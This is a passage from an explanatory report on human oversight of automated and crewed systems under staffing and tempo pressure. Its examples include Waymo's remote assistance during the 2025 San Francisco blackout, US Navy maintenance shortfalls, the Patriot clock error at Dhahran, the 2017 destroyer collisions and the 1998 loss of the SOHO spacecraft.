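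Fast answers can also be wrong. The senator's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and a long queue pressures them to answer faster at the expense of correctness.

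Working hours and breaks vary widely between companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, assigns its remote staff to 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets tired agents log out whenever they need to and passes their tasks to others, which works well as long as other agents are free.

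### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

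| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars have no notable trouble for hours |
| 3:00 p.m. | Cars begin returning to the depot because Waymo's own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

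Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests. The problem lasted most of an hour, so repeated calls seem a likelier cause than a single burst. If all 829 cars had called at once and 70 agents had each taken 30 seconds per answer, the agents would have cleared the queue in about six minutes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of more than eight per car, and each crossing could produce another request. However, Waymo has not published its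 staffing for that day, and some agents may not have been certified for these requests.

Emergency services also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A company spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that Waymo's staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and first responders moved two. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that a stuck robotaxi delayed the fire crew heading to the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

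Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since Waymo had five hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

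Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes address power failures. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, this time after cars stopped on flooded streets.

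### Paying for the surge

The obvious remedy is to employ more people. To answer 1,000 simultaneous two-minute calls within ten minutes, the delivery company would need 200 people on duty, and on an ordinary day each would work for about one minute an hour. Sharing staff between cities makes this cheaper, because agents elsewhere can help when one city has a blackout, but it does not help when a software fault stops the whole fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they could add agents as demand rose, but could not say how many extra staff they had hired for surges.

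If a company keeps too little spare capacity, other people may have to provide it. The head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her first responders had become "default roadside assistance." According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agree that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles. A state law now requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, so the companies must have enough hotline staff for the busiest days.

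Ranking calls by urgency costs less than hiring more staff. If 50 of the 1,000 calls are urgent, seven people can answer those in about 15 minutes, although the last non-urgent call still waits almost five hours. The vehicles have to recognize which calls are urgent, and a mistake could put a car that is blocking an ambulance at the back of the queue. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so staff may also have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately could not work out the right order.

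One decision can also serve many vehicles. Marking a blackout region, as Waymo does, replaces many individual confirmations. This may be the most effective remedy for a shared problem, but a mistake affects every car in the region.

A company can also limit its fleet according to how quickly it could clear a surge. Seven people can answer 105 two-minute calls in half an hour, so a company that promised to clear any surge in that time could run only 105 vehicles, although the same staff could handle average demand from about 2,100. Few companies would accept losing that much business every day, but they can reduce the fleet when trouble starts. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer vehicles available when necessary. This works only if the company acts early, because cars already stuck in traffic cannot easily leave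 the road.

The remaining option is to make it harmless for a system to wait for its overseer. A delivery vehicle in a parking space can wait five hours for an answer with little consequence beyond a late parcel, while one in an intersection may block an ambulance within minutes. Aurora says its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that stops in its lane may protect its passenger but still endanger others, and Stanford CIS argues for a minimum standard for safe stops.

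A well-chosen stopping place works only while the vehicle has power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent who can help a stopped car around an obstacle can't move one with a dead battery, so someone has to go and retrieve it.

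## Maintenance and staffing between visits

Unlike a robotaxi, which can wait for a tow truck when it breaks down, a warship may be months away from its shipyard, and its crew has to keep it working until it returns. Over the last 30 years, the US Navy has put fewer sailors on many of its ships and left more of the upkeep to contractors in port. This saves wages, but maintenance that the smaller crew cannot finish has to wait for the next port visit, and some problems get worse in the meantime.

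### What small crews leave undone

The Navy divides upkeep into three levels. At sea, the crew inspects, lubricates and adjusts equipment and replaces small parts. For harder jobs, the ship stops in port, typically for two to six weeks. Every two or three years, it enters a shipyard for overhauls that can last six months or longer. Between visits, only the crew maintains the ship, so a small leak that nobody fixes at sea may grow before the ship reaches the shipyard.

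GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) studies in detail how crews cope with maintenance. GAO surveyed the executive officers (the second in command) of 232 surface ships, aircraft carriers and submarines, and 91% responded. Its staff also interviewed more than 140 leaders and held discussions with more than 200 sailors during visits to 25 ships. The table shows the share of executive officers who found the work moderately to extremely difficult with the resources they had.

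| Resource | Routine maintenance | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sailors assigned, ship under way | 43% | 63% |
| Classroom training | 64% | 75% |
| On-the-job training | 33% | 55% |
| Spare parts aboard | 73% | 88% |
| Other materials aboard | 42% | 58% |

These are opinions, and "moderately difficult" is a broad category. Executive officers also have an interest in getting more sailors. But they complained about spare parts more often than about crew size, which suggests that extra sailors alone would not solve the problem.

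According to Navy data, the ships that GAO counted needed 84,379 enlisted sailors in November 2023 and had 70,705, a shortfall of 16%. Even fewer could work on a given day, because some sailors are ill, on leave or on loan to another ship. When GAO checked one aircraft carrier on a weekday in port, 83% of its assigned crew reported for duty. A ship with 84% of its required crew and the same attendance would have about 70% of the people it needs.

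Maintenance divisions can be more understaffed than the ship as a whole. On one submarine, the division that looks after power generation, ventilation and refrigeration had 18 positions, but only 12 sailors reported for duty, three of them borrowed from other ships. Task & Purpose describes a ship whose electronics division had shrunk from 28 people to 11, only eight of them fully qualified for maintenance.

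The required number may itself be too low. The Navy calculates it partly from cards that list the steps, people and time for each maintenance task. One card assigned a high-voltage job to one sailor, but GAO's staff watched two do it because working alone would have been unsafe. The Navy adds 30% to the listed times to cover setting up and cleaning up, but officers said that this work takes longer. The Navy cut the allowance to 15% in 2002 without the required analysis and did not restore the old figure until 2013. During those years, ships appeared to need fewer people for the same work.

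On the other hand, a shortage can grow because the required crew size has risen. A U.S. Navy article attributes many empty positions to a 2017 review that added jobs to ships. In fiscal year 2020, destroyers had an average of 25 more sailors than in 2012. The gap between required and actual crew sizes is therefore a poor measure of whether staffing has improved.

#### Skills and parts

New sailors learn basic maintenance in a classroom before they join a ship, but the course does not usually cover troubleshooting, which Navy training officials regard as a more advanced skill that sailors develop on the job. That works when an experienced colleague can teach them, but on short-staffed ships, junior sailors sometimes fill senior positions. One respondent told GAO that a sailor and a supervisor may both be doing a repair for the first time.

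The Navy wants a ship to have at least 65% of the items that its crew requests. From 2017 to 2022, ships had about half of them on average, and only 6% of ships met the target. If a repair needs two different parts and each has an independent 50% chance of being aboard, the crew can start it right away only a quarter of the time. When a part is missing, crews often take it from another ship. Sailors on one submarine listed 222 items that had gone to 17 other submarines during a maintenance period. The transfers got the other submarines to sea, but the 222 items still needed to be replaced.

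GAO had found earlier that higher maintenance costs offset the savings from smaller crews. This weakens the financial case for cutting crews, but it does not show that every extra sailor saves as much as he costs. A sailor who cannot get a part or diagnose a fault adds to wage costs without reducing repair costs much.

#### Since the survey

Staffing has improved since GAO's survey. In 2025, the Navy told senators that it expected to fill up to 2,000 empty positions at sea by the end of September and another 8,000 over the following year, according to ClearanceJobs. By April 2026, nearly all ships had about 90% or more of their positions filled, according to a Stars and Stripes (2026) interview with the Navy's top officer. The share of sailors who matched the specific job they held was almost as high. If only 83% of assigned sailors reported for duty, as on the carrier, a ship with 90% of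 its positions filled would have about three-quarters of its full crew at work.

The Navy agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, including those for better data on who is available for duty and more realistic maintenance cards. By March 2026 it had carried out one of them, according to *Military Readiness*, a GAO statement to the Senate (Maurer, 2026).

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy took minimal crewing furthest with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. It planned a core crew of about 40, compared with roughly 200 on its older frigates. Automation would reduce the work of running the ship, and contractors would do much of the maintenance in port, so the crew would mostly just operate the ship between the contractors' visits.

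The Navy tried this on USS Freedom, the first ship of the class, during a deployment to Singapore in 2013. It had already raised the core crew to 50, but GAO reported in 2014 that they still slept only about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. Because the Navy had moved work ashore to reduce the crew, the ship also had to return to port about every 25 days for contractors to do preventive maintenance, which limited how far it could go.

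Between December 2015 and September 2016, five of these ships had serious engineering failures. Sailors doing maintenance on USS Fort Worth in Singapore ran the gears that connect the engines to the propulsion shafts without enough lubricating oil. The damage kept the ship there for more than seven months.

Three crews had been rotating between two ships, so sailors often handed their problems to someone else. In 2016, the Navy switched to two alternating crews for each ship, hoping to give them a stronger sense of ownership. It also merged the core crew with the specialists who operated the ship's interchangeable weapons and sensors into a single crew of about 70. Later it formed teams of sailors ashore to take over some of the contractors' routine work.

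This history counts against minimal crewing, but not decisively, because the ships had other problems. One of the two versions had a design defect in its gears, which a larger crew could not have corrected. Both versions were new, and the Navy was developing their weapons at the same time. The gear problem and the cancellation of planned anti-submarine equipment were major reasons the Navy retired USS Sioux City in 2023, after less than five years of service. A fair test would compare crews of different sizes on otherwise identical ships.

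The Navy's response to the breakdowns is better evidence about crewing than the breakdowns themselves, because the Navy moved away from small crews and contractor maintenance despite strong financial reasons to keep both.

### How a backlog compounds

A slightly understaffed ship may look well maintained for a long time. Suppose maintenance takes five more hours a week than the crew can spare. After a year, the backlog is 260 hours, or about six and a half weeks of work for one person. If the deferred jobs get no worse, a visiting team can clear them in one stop.

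Deferred work often creates more work, however. A loose seal lets in water, and the water corrodes a bearing. If each hour of deferred work adds 2% more work a week, the backlog after n weeks is

*5 × (1.02ⁿ − 1) / 0.02 hours.*

The 2% is an invented figure, but it shows how quickly a small shortage can become a large one:

| Time | Backlog if it creates no extra work | Backlog if it grows 2% a week | Extra hours a week needed to stop the growth |
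|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 130 hours | 168 hours | 8 |
| 1 year | 260 hours | 450 hours | 14 |
| 2 years | 520 hours | 1,710 hours | 39 |

At the start, one more sailor for five hours a week would have prevented the backlog. After a year, it takes 14 extra hours a week to stop the backlog from growing and 19 to clear it within another year. After two years, it takes about one additional full-time worker to keep it from growing.

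The same amount of labor also achieves more when it is spread over the year, because jobs have less time to grow before contractors reach them. If contractors do 260 hours of work at the end of each year, 190 hours of work remain after the first visit, and these grow to more than 530 by the second. If they instead do 65 hours every three months, only about 52 hours remain at the end of the first year.

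Some jobs do not grow when they are deferred. A broken cabin door handle can be left for a year without damaging anything else, while a leak above an electrical panel may need repair the same day. A crew short of time should therefore do the jobs that would grow fastest or stop the ship, even if this leaves more jobs undone.

The length of the list can mislead. In fiscal year 2023, the Navy's total backlog of sailor-led maintenance fell, although it rose on submarines. But the backlog of jobs serious enough to limit a ship's mission grew by about 8%. These jobs made up only about 3% of the total, so the increase hardly affected it. GAO also notes that each job counts equally, regardless of how long it takes. A crew could shorten its list by doing many quick jobs and leaving one that takes a month.

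Owners who defer maintenance on a machine because they expect to retire it risk having to keep it in service in worse condition. The Navy canceled maintenance on nearly a third of its aging amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft, because it wanted to dispose of them early. Congress then prohibited it from retiring some of them. According to Maurer, those ships fell into further disrepair and needed more work at later visits. By March 2024, half of the 32 amphibious ships were in poor condition. GAO analyzed ten shipyard periods that began in fiscal years 2022 through 2024. The Navy completed one on schedule, and the other nine ran more than 3,000 days late in total.

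A late shipyard visit can delay the ones after it, because a ship that occupies a dock keeps the next one out. The Maritime Executive's *GAO Critical of US Navy Saying Submarines Are Idle*, an account of a GAO report from August 2026, reports that the Navy lost more than 15,000 operational days over ten years while active attack submarines waited for a shipyard or stayed there longer than planned. Public shipyards finished only about 11% of their submarine overhauls on time. The waiting submarines still had their crews, so more sailors would not have made the docks available sooner. Waiting time for active submarines has since fallen from 1,518 days in fiscal year 2022 to 166 in 2025, but overhauls have become longer.

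Lack of money does not fully explain the delays. GAO's *Navy Surface Ships* (2025) reports that from fiscal years 2020 through 2023, Congress gave the Navy about $1 billion more for surface-ship maintenance than it had requested. The Navy committed nearly all of the $25.9 billion it received. Docks, skilled workers and parts can take years to add, so an owner who lets a backlog grow cannot count on clearing it later by spending more.

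### Ships with nobody aboard

A ship without a crew doesn't need bunks, food or fresh water, but it also has no one aboard to notice an odd smell near a pump and tighten a fitting. It has to carry enough spare capacity to survive every fault until it reaches port, or someone has to go out to it.

The US Navy has wanted large uncrewed ships that can stay at sea for weeks. Congress required it to show first that their engines and generators could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without preventive or corrective maintenance. By 2024, the Navy and several manufacturers had announced successful runs on test stands ashore.

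A successful 720-hour run is good evidence that the engine can last a month without fresh oil or a new filter, since those needs are fairly predictable. It is much weaker evidence that random failures are rare. An engine that fails at a constant rate, once every 720 hours on average, has a 37% chance of completing the run. Even an engine that fails every 313 hours on average will complete it one time in ten.

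An engine must average about 6,800 hours between failures to have a 90% chance of running for 30 days without one. To establish this with 90% confidence, testers would need about 22 30-day runs with no failures. They could run several engines at once, but would still have to pay for nearly two years of running time.

The engine is also only one part of the ship. If a vessel has 50 other essential components, and each has a 99% chance of surviving the month, the chance that all 50 survive is about 61%. At sea, salt, vibration and fouled water intakes add problems that may never occur on a test stand.

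Early voyages still needed some human help. Sea Hunter, an experimental uncrewed vessel, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2018 and 2019. Its builder, Leidos, called this the first such voyage without a crew, but people from an escort ship briefly boarded to check its electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage showed that the vessel could navigate across an ocean by itself, but not that its machinery could keep running without anyone nearby.

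DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later built a vessel called Defiant with no provision for people aboard. Its designers wanted it to keep working after individual parts failed, because nobody would be there to replace them. A ship with several smaller engines instead of one large one, for example, can lose an engine and continue more slowly. This is often more realistic than finding an engine that never fails, but each failure uses up some spare capacity. The owner has to know how much is left and recall the ship before it runs out.

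### Maintenance-free operating periods

In the 1990s, Britain's Royal Air Force developed a way to specify this kind of reliability. During a maintenance-free operating period, an aircraft must be able to carry out all its assigned missions without maintenance and without faults that restrict what the crew can do. In the maintenance recovery period that follows, engineers restore the aircraft so that it can complete the next operating period.

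Buyers had usually specified the mean time between failures, which gives only an average. An aircraft with a mean of 150 hours may fail in its second hour, and with a constant failure rate it has only a 37% chance of flying 150 hours without a fault. In general, if the mean is m hours, the chance of completing a period of x hours is

*e^(−x/m).*

To complete 150 hours with 95% probability, the aircraft needs a mean time between failures of about 2,900 hours. Improving every part enough to reach this would be very expensive. If two identical units can each do the whole job and fail independently, each needs a mean of only about 590 hours. One unit can then fail without needing maintenance, as long as the other lasts until the recovery period.

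This arrangement puts heavy demands on the recovery period. Engineers have to find and replace the units that have already failed, even though the aircraft has been flying normally, or it will start the next operating period without a backup. They also have to identify parts that still work but are unlikely to last another 150 hours. If their predictions are poor, they will either miss a worn part or throw away many good ones.

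Commanders benefit because they can better predict when an aircraft will need maintenance. An air force can send an aircraft to a base with few mechanics if it has good reason to expect two weeks without repairs. The same would be true of a pump on a remote platform. But the maintenance still has to be done, and doing it in fewer visits means engineers disturb more of the machine at once.

### When the visit causes the fault

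During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington worked as an operational researcher for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, which hunted submarines. Its bombers had a scheduled inspection after every 50 hours of flying. The researchers counted unscheduled repairs by how many hours an aircraft had flown since its last inspection.

The researchers found that repairs were most frequent right after an inspection and declined over the following hours, with no sign of a rise towards the end of the 50 hours. If the inspections had been preventing breakdowns, repairs should have been rarest just after an inspection and become more common as the next one approached. Waddington concluded that the inspections were doing harm by disturbing machines that had been working well enough. Engineers now call this the Waddington effect.

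Inspecting or repairing a machine can easily cause new faults. Removing a panel may strain a cable behind it, and a new part may have a manufacturing defect that would have shown up years ago in the old one. In 1983, Eastern Air Lines mechanics replaced the devices that detect metal particles in the oil of a three-engine jet, but left out the rubber seals on all three engines. Oil leaked from every engine on the flight from Miami to Nassau. The crew shut one down as a precaution, and the other two then failed. The crew restarted the first engine and landed safely in Miami. Having three engines gave little protection because the mechanics had made the same mistake on each one.

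Shipyard visits can cause less dramatic problems. A respondent told GAO that every time a ship came out of major maintenance, its crew had to catch up on repairs. Visits can also improve a ship's equipment but leave the crew less able to fix it, because their information is out of date. On one ship, nobody had documented changes to the electrical system, so sailors had to draw their own circuit diagrams before they could repair it. GAO also compared the dates of 115 ships' spare-parts lists with their latest shipyard visits and found that most of the lists might be outdated. In some cases, the list was updated more than a year after the visit ended.

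#### Other explanations of the curve

Waddington's curve does not by itself prove that mechanics were damaging the bombers. Pilots who know that an inspection is five hours away may leave a minor defect until then, which would reduce unscheduled repairs late in the cycle. They may also look harder for defects on the first flights after an inspection. Both habits would produce a falling curve even if the mechanics did perfect work.

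Differences between aircraft could produce the same pattern, depending on how the researchers counted. In a fleet of 100 bombers, for example, 20 might be unreliable, with a 5% chance of failing in each hour, while the other 80 have a 1% chance. If the count drops each bomber after its first failure, the average failure rate falls from 1.8% an hour at the start to about 1.2% after 40 hours. The rate falls because most of the unreliable bombers have left the count, not because any bomber has become more reliable. This explanation fails if bombers rejoin the count after repair with their hours since inspection unchanged.

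New parts are another possible cause. If replacements often fail early, an inspection that installs many of them will lead to more repairs for a while, even if the mechanics fit them correctly. The remedy would then be better parts, or running the parts for a period before installing them, rather than more careful work by the mechanics.

Repair records could distinguish between some of these explanations. Damage by mechanics should appear mainly in the systems they opened, while a change in how pilots report defects should also affect untouched systems. The best test would randomly assign similar aircraft to shorter or longer inspection intervals and compare their total repairs and losses. The lack of a rise in defects before the next inspection is harder to explain in other ways, though underreporting late in the interval could have hidden a rise. It suggests that many of the bombers could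 have flown for more than 50 hours without becoming less reliable.

#### Parts that do not wear out on schedule

Airlines reached a similar conclusion with much more data. In 1978, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a study for the US Department of Defense. Only about 11% of the types of aircraft components they examined became clearly more likely to fail as they aged. A fixed age limit would do little good for the other 89%. The largest group, 68% of the types, had a higher chance of failure soon after installation and a constant one after that.

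If a component is most likely to fail when new, replacing it at a fixed age can make the aircraft less reliable, because the old part has survived that early period and the new one has not. Airlines had already begun to reduce scheduled overhauls. The original maintenance program for the DC-8 required them for 339 items, while the program for the later DC-10 required them for seven.

The 68% does not apply to all machinery. The US Navy later found in comparable studies that early failures dominated in about 29% of the component types on its surface ships and only 6% on its submarines. In both studies, most types still showed no clear wear-out age. The percentages count types of components, not failures, so one type that does wear out may matter more than many that do not.

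Good maintenance also makes it harder to learn how machines fail. Engineers work hardest to prevent the most dangerous failures, so they have the least data on them. For example, if an airline always replaces a part at 5,000 hours, its records cannot show whether the part would have started to fail at 6,000.

Nowlan and Heap wanted mechanics to check the condition of parts that give a warning before they fail, and to replace them only when they showed signs of failure. They also wanted regular tests of hidden functions, such as a spare pump's ability to start. They objected to taking apart working equipment merely because it had reached a certain age. A mechanic can find wear in a bearing without much risk by measuring its temperature from outside, but opening the housing may let in grit that destroys the bearing.

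#### How harmful visits change the interval

The formula for the cheapest review interval, T = √(2c/(λk)), assumes that a visit costs c and does no harm. If each visit also has a probability q of causing one-off damage that costs d, the expected cost of the visit rises to c + qd. The cheapest interval becomes

*T = √(2(c + qd)/(λk)).*

In the hidden water leak example, a review cost $200 and the best interval between reviews was 38 days. If one review in 20 breaks a fitting and causes $6,000 of damage, the expected damage adds $300 to the cost of each review. At $500 per review, the best interval is about 60 days, so an owner who counts only the mechanic's bill will schedule reviews too often.

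This result depends on the damage being immediately apparent. A mechanic may instead leave behind a hidden fault, such as a closed valve that keeps the spare pump from delivering water. If each visit does this with probability q and the next visit finds it, the fault lasts for a full interval. More frequent visits then cause more of these faults but also find each one sooner, and the two effects cancel out. The spare pump's unavailability becomes approximately

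*λT/2 + q.*

If a pump fails 0.1 times a year and each test visit has a 2% chance of leaving a hidden fault, the pump is unavailable about 7% of the time with yearly tests and about 2.4% with monthly tests. Faults left by the visits account for two percentage points of each figure, and no change of schedule can remove that part.

A test after the work can catch mistakes made during the visit. If the mechanic puts the pump back into service, runs it under load and detects nine out of ten mistakes before leaving, the contribution from visits drops from 2% to 0.2%. The test has to come after the last valve is back in position, because a mistake made after the test will stay hidden until the next visit.

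When two machines back each other up, it also helps to have different people work on them during a visit. Airlines that fly twin-engine jets far from the nearest airport follow similar rules for engines and other critical systems, and need additional checks when they cannot avoid using the same person. The owner of two spare pumps could have different mechanics service them in alternate months. A faulty procedure might still disable one pump, but that pump's next test could reveal the mistake before anyone repeated it on the other.

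## Operational tempo and skipped checks

Every inspection, repair and test takes time that the machine or its crew could have spent working. Operational tempo is how hard and how long an owner uses equipment and crews, relative to the time left for rest, training and repair. War, a crowded science schedule or the closure of a neighboring depot can raise it, and so can competition among AI developers to release first.

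### How tempo weakens oversight

If a pump runs 120 hours a week and needs an hour of upkeep for every ten hours of running, upkeep takes 12 of its 48 idle hours. If the owner runs it for 150 hours, use rises by only a quarter, but upkeep takes 15 of the remaining 18 hours. At 153 hours, the upkeep no longer fits in the week, and some of it has to wait.

The effects of several moderate changes can also multiply. The average number of undetected faults in a machine is the rate at which faults arrive times the average delay in finding them. Suppose an owner doubles a machine's running hours, so that faults arrive twice as often. The mechanic is busy elsewhere and tired, so he comes every two weeks instead of every week and catches 50% of existing faults at each visit instead of 80%. Under the delay formula for imperfect reviews, the average delay quadruples from about 5 days to 21, and the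 machine carries eight times as many undetected faults.

People keep skipping checks partly because skipping them usually does no harm. If a check prevents an accident one time in 500, a crew that skips it 100 times still has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident. After that many skips with no accident, the check looks like a waste of time to the crew.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot air defense system to protect Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. A battery was supposed to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army put Patriots in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles and left them running. On February 25, 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces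 the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since its last start and converted the count to seconds when it predicted where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the resulting error as 2⁻²⁰ of the running time, or about one second in a million. After 100 hours it came to

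*360,000 seconds × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds.*

The error would have mattered little if every time in the calculation had shared it, because the prediction depends on the difference between two times. But according to Skeel, programmers had made the conversion more accurate in some parts of the program and missed others. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. The result was that the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place, by a distance equal to the time error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO gives these figures:

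| Hours since restart | Time error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 meters |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 meters |
| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 meters |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 meters |

The distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters. Either shift is far too large, because the system loses its target once the shift reaches 50%, after about 20 hours.

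Restarting the computer sets the clock back to zero and takes 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20% or less and taken at most four and a half minutes a day. Dhahran had six batteries, so they could have been restarted one at a time.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that crews usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours of operation. The restart was a side effect of how the Army used the system, and crews did not know why it mattered, so nobody had reason to preserve it when the use changed.

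The Army also had a warning. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear of an unexpected shutdown. On February 11, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later but did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the answer takes one line of arithmetic. A message to users on February 21 warned about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. (The Army documents give an earlier arrival date and mention no warning to users, but GAO's later review is more thorough.)

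The battery's 100-hour run must have begun at about the time of that message. A single restart in response would not have protected it four days later, but an instruction to restart every eight hours would have. The soldiers might still have died, though. Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds, so a restart might only have let the battery attempt an interception.

### The destroyer collisions of 2017

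In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship, and in August the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore. Seventeen sailors died in the two collisions. Both destroyers were based in Japan, where the Navy had been using its ships especially hard.

The fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, while the number deployed overseas stayed at about 100. Each ship therefore had to spend about a fifth more of its time deployed. GAO told the Senate in September 2017 that the Navy had lengthened deployments and shortened or postponed training and maintenance to meet demand. Its figures for how the Navy planned the time of cruisers and destroyers show where the training went:

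| Planned use of time | Based in the US | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment (kept ready to deploy) | 36% | 0% |

Navy staff called the arrangement in Japan "train on the margins," meaning that crews trained whenever they found time. The Navy planned for ships there to spend a larger share of their time in maintenance than ships based in the US, but in shorter periods, and it put off some heavier work until a ship returned to the US after seven to ten years.

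Certification should have caught the lack of training. Crews need current certificates in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. In January 2015, 7% of the certificates of cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired, and by June 2017, 37% had. More than two-thirds of the expired certificates had been out of date for at least five months. According to WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017), these figures covered 11 ships, and the Fitzgerald and the McCain both had worse training records than the average warship in the Pacific.

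Ships sailed with expired certificates, and many operated under Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plans, waivers that let them sail without the equipment and training that Navy instructions required. GAO found that some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week, which left them less than ten hours a day for sleep and everything else.

GAO had reported the missing training time in May 2015 and recommended a schedule that the ships in Japan could sustain. The Defense Department agreed and said that year that it had revised the schedules. When GAO asked again in August 2017, the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers were still under review, and no ship was using them.

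The Navy published its own review that November. The Navy's top officer, Admiral John Richardson, admitted that demand for certified ships "exceeded the quantity that could be supplied," as quoted in Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review* reports that the review panel blamed a decades-long drive for efficiency, including smaller crews and less training for officers, and that an internal Navy report had found the same in 2009.

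GAO's figures show that the Navy had a working measure of the problem and kept sending the ships out as it got worse. This evidence does not establish what happened on either bridge. The figures describe a group of ships, most of which were not in a collision, and when GAO testified, the Navy had not yet published its findings.

Later audits suggest that the reforms changed written policy sooner than they changed staffing on ships. GAO reported in 2021 that the Navy still routinely assigned ships fewer sailors than they needed to operate safely, based on its own workload studies, and that it had understated the shortfall. GAO's 2024 survey still showed crew shortages, seven years after the collisions.

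### Five hours at SOHO

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a European spacecraft that observes the sun from a point about a million miles from Earth, and NASA runs its daily operations. By 1998 it had finished its two-year main mission, and the ground team was revising its procedures to save money, lose less observing time and make the gyroscopes last longer.

On June 24 the team started a routine gyroscope calibration, followed immediately by an adjustment to the wheels that steer the craft. The team had previously done such work in separate blocks, each within one 12-hour day shift. The joint NASA/ESA investigation (1998) found that the new plan ran through June 29 with no extra staff and no spare time.

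SOHO's safe mode was designed to hold for at least 48 hours while people worked out what was wrong. It relied on one gyroscope, Gyro A, to sense whether the craft was rolling. The team had switched Gyro A off after the calibration to reduce wear, and the onboard computer should have restarted it when safe mode began. But the revised procedure lacked the command that enabled the restart.

A separate error in Gyro B's settings made SOHO's roll look 20 times faster than it was, and the craft entered safe mode at 7:16 p.m. The team corrected Gyro B and began the recovery about two hours later. The recovery script required someone to confirm that Gyro A was spinning, but nobody did. Gyro A was stopped, so it read zero, and the computer applied its usual drift correction to that reading. The corrected value indicated a roll, so the computer fired thrusters to stop it, which started a real roll.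 Gyro B detected this, and SOHO went back into safe mode at 10:35 p.m.

The two gyroscopes now gave conflicting readings. The team turned off Gyro B, which was working correctly, because they thought it was faulty. They started another recovery 46 minutes after the second alarm. The roll grew until SOHO could no longer control its orientation, and contact ended at about 12:44 a.m., less than five and a half hours after the first alarm. The team may not have had the full 48 hours, because safe mode was itself unstable without Gyro A. But the investigators concluded that checking Gyro A at any point that evening would have prevented the loss.

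The team had passed up several other chances:

- The last data recorded before each alarm would have shown that Gyro A was off, but the old control room could not display it conveniently, a defect that staff had reported in 1994.
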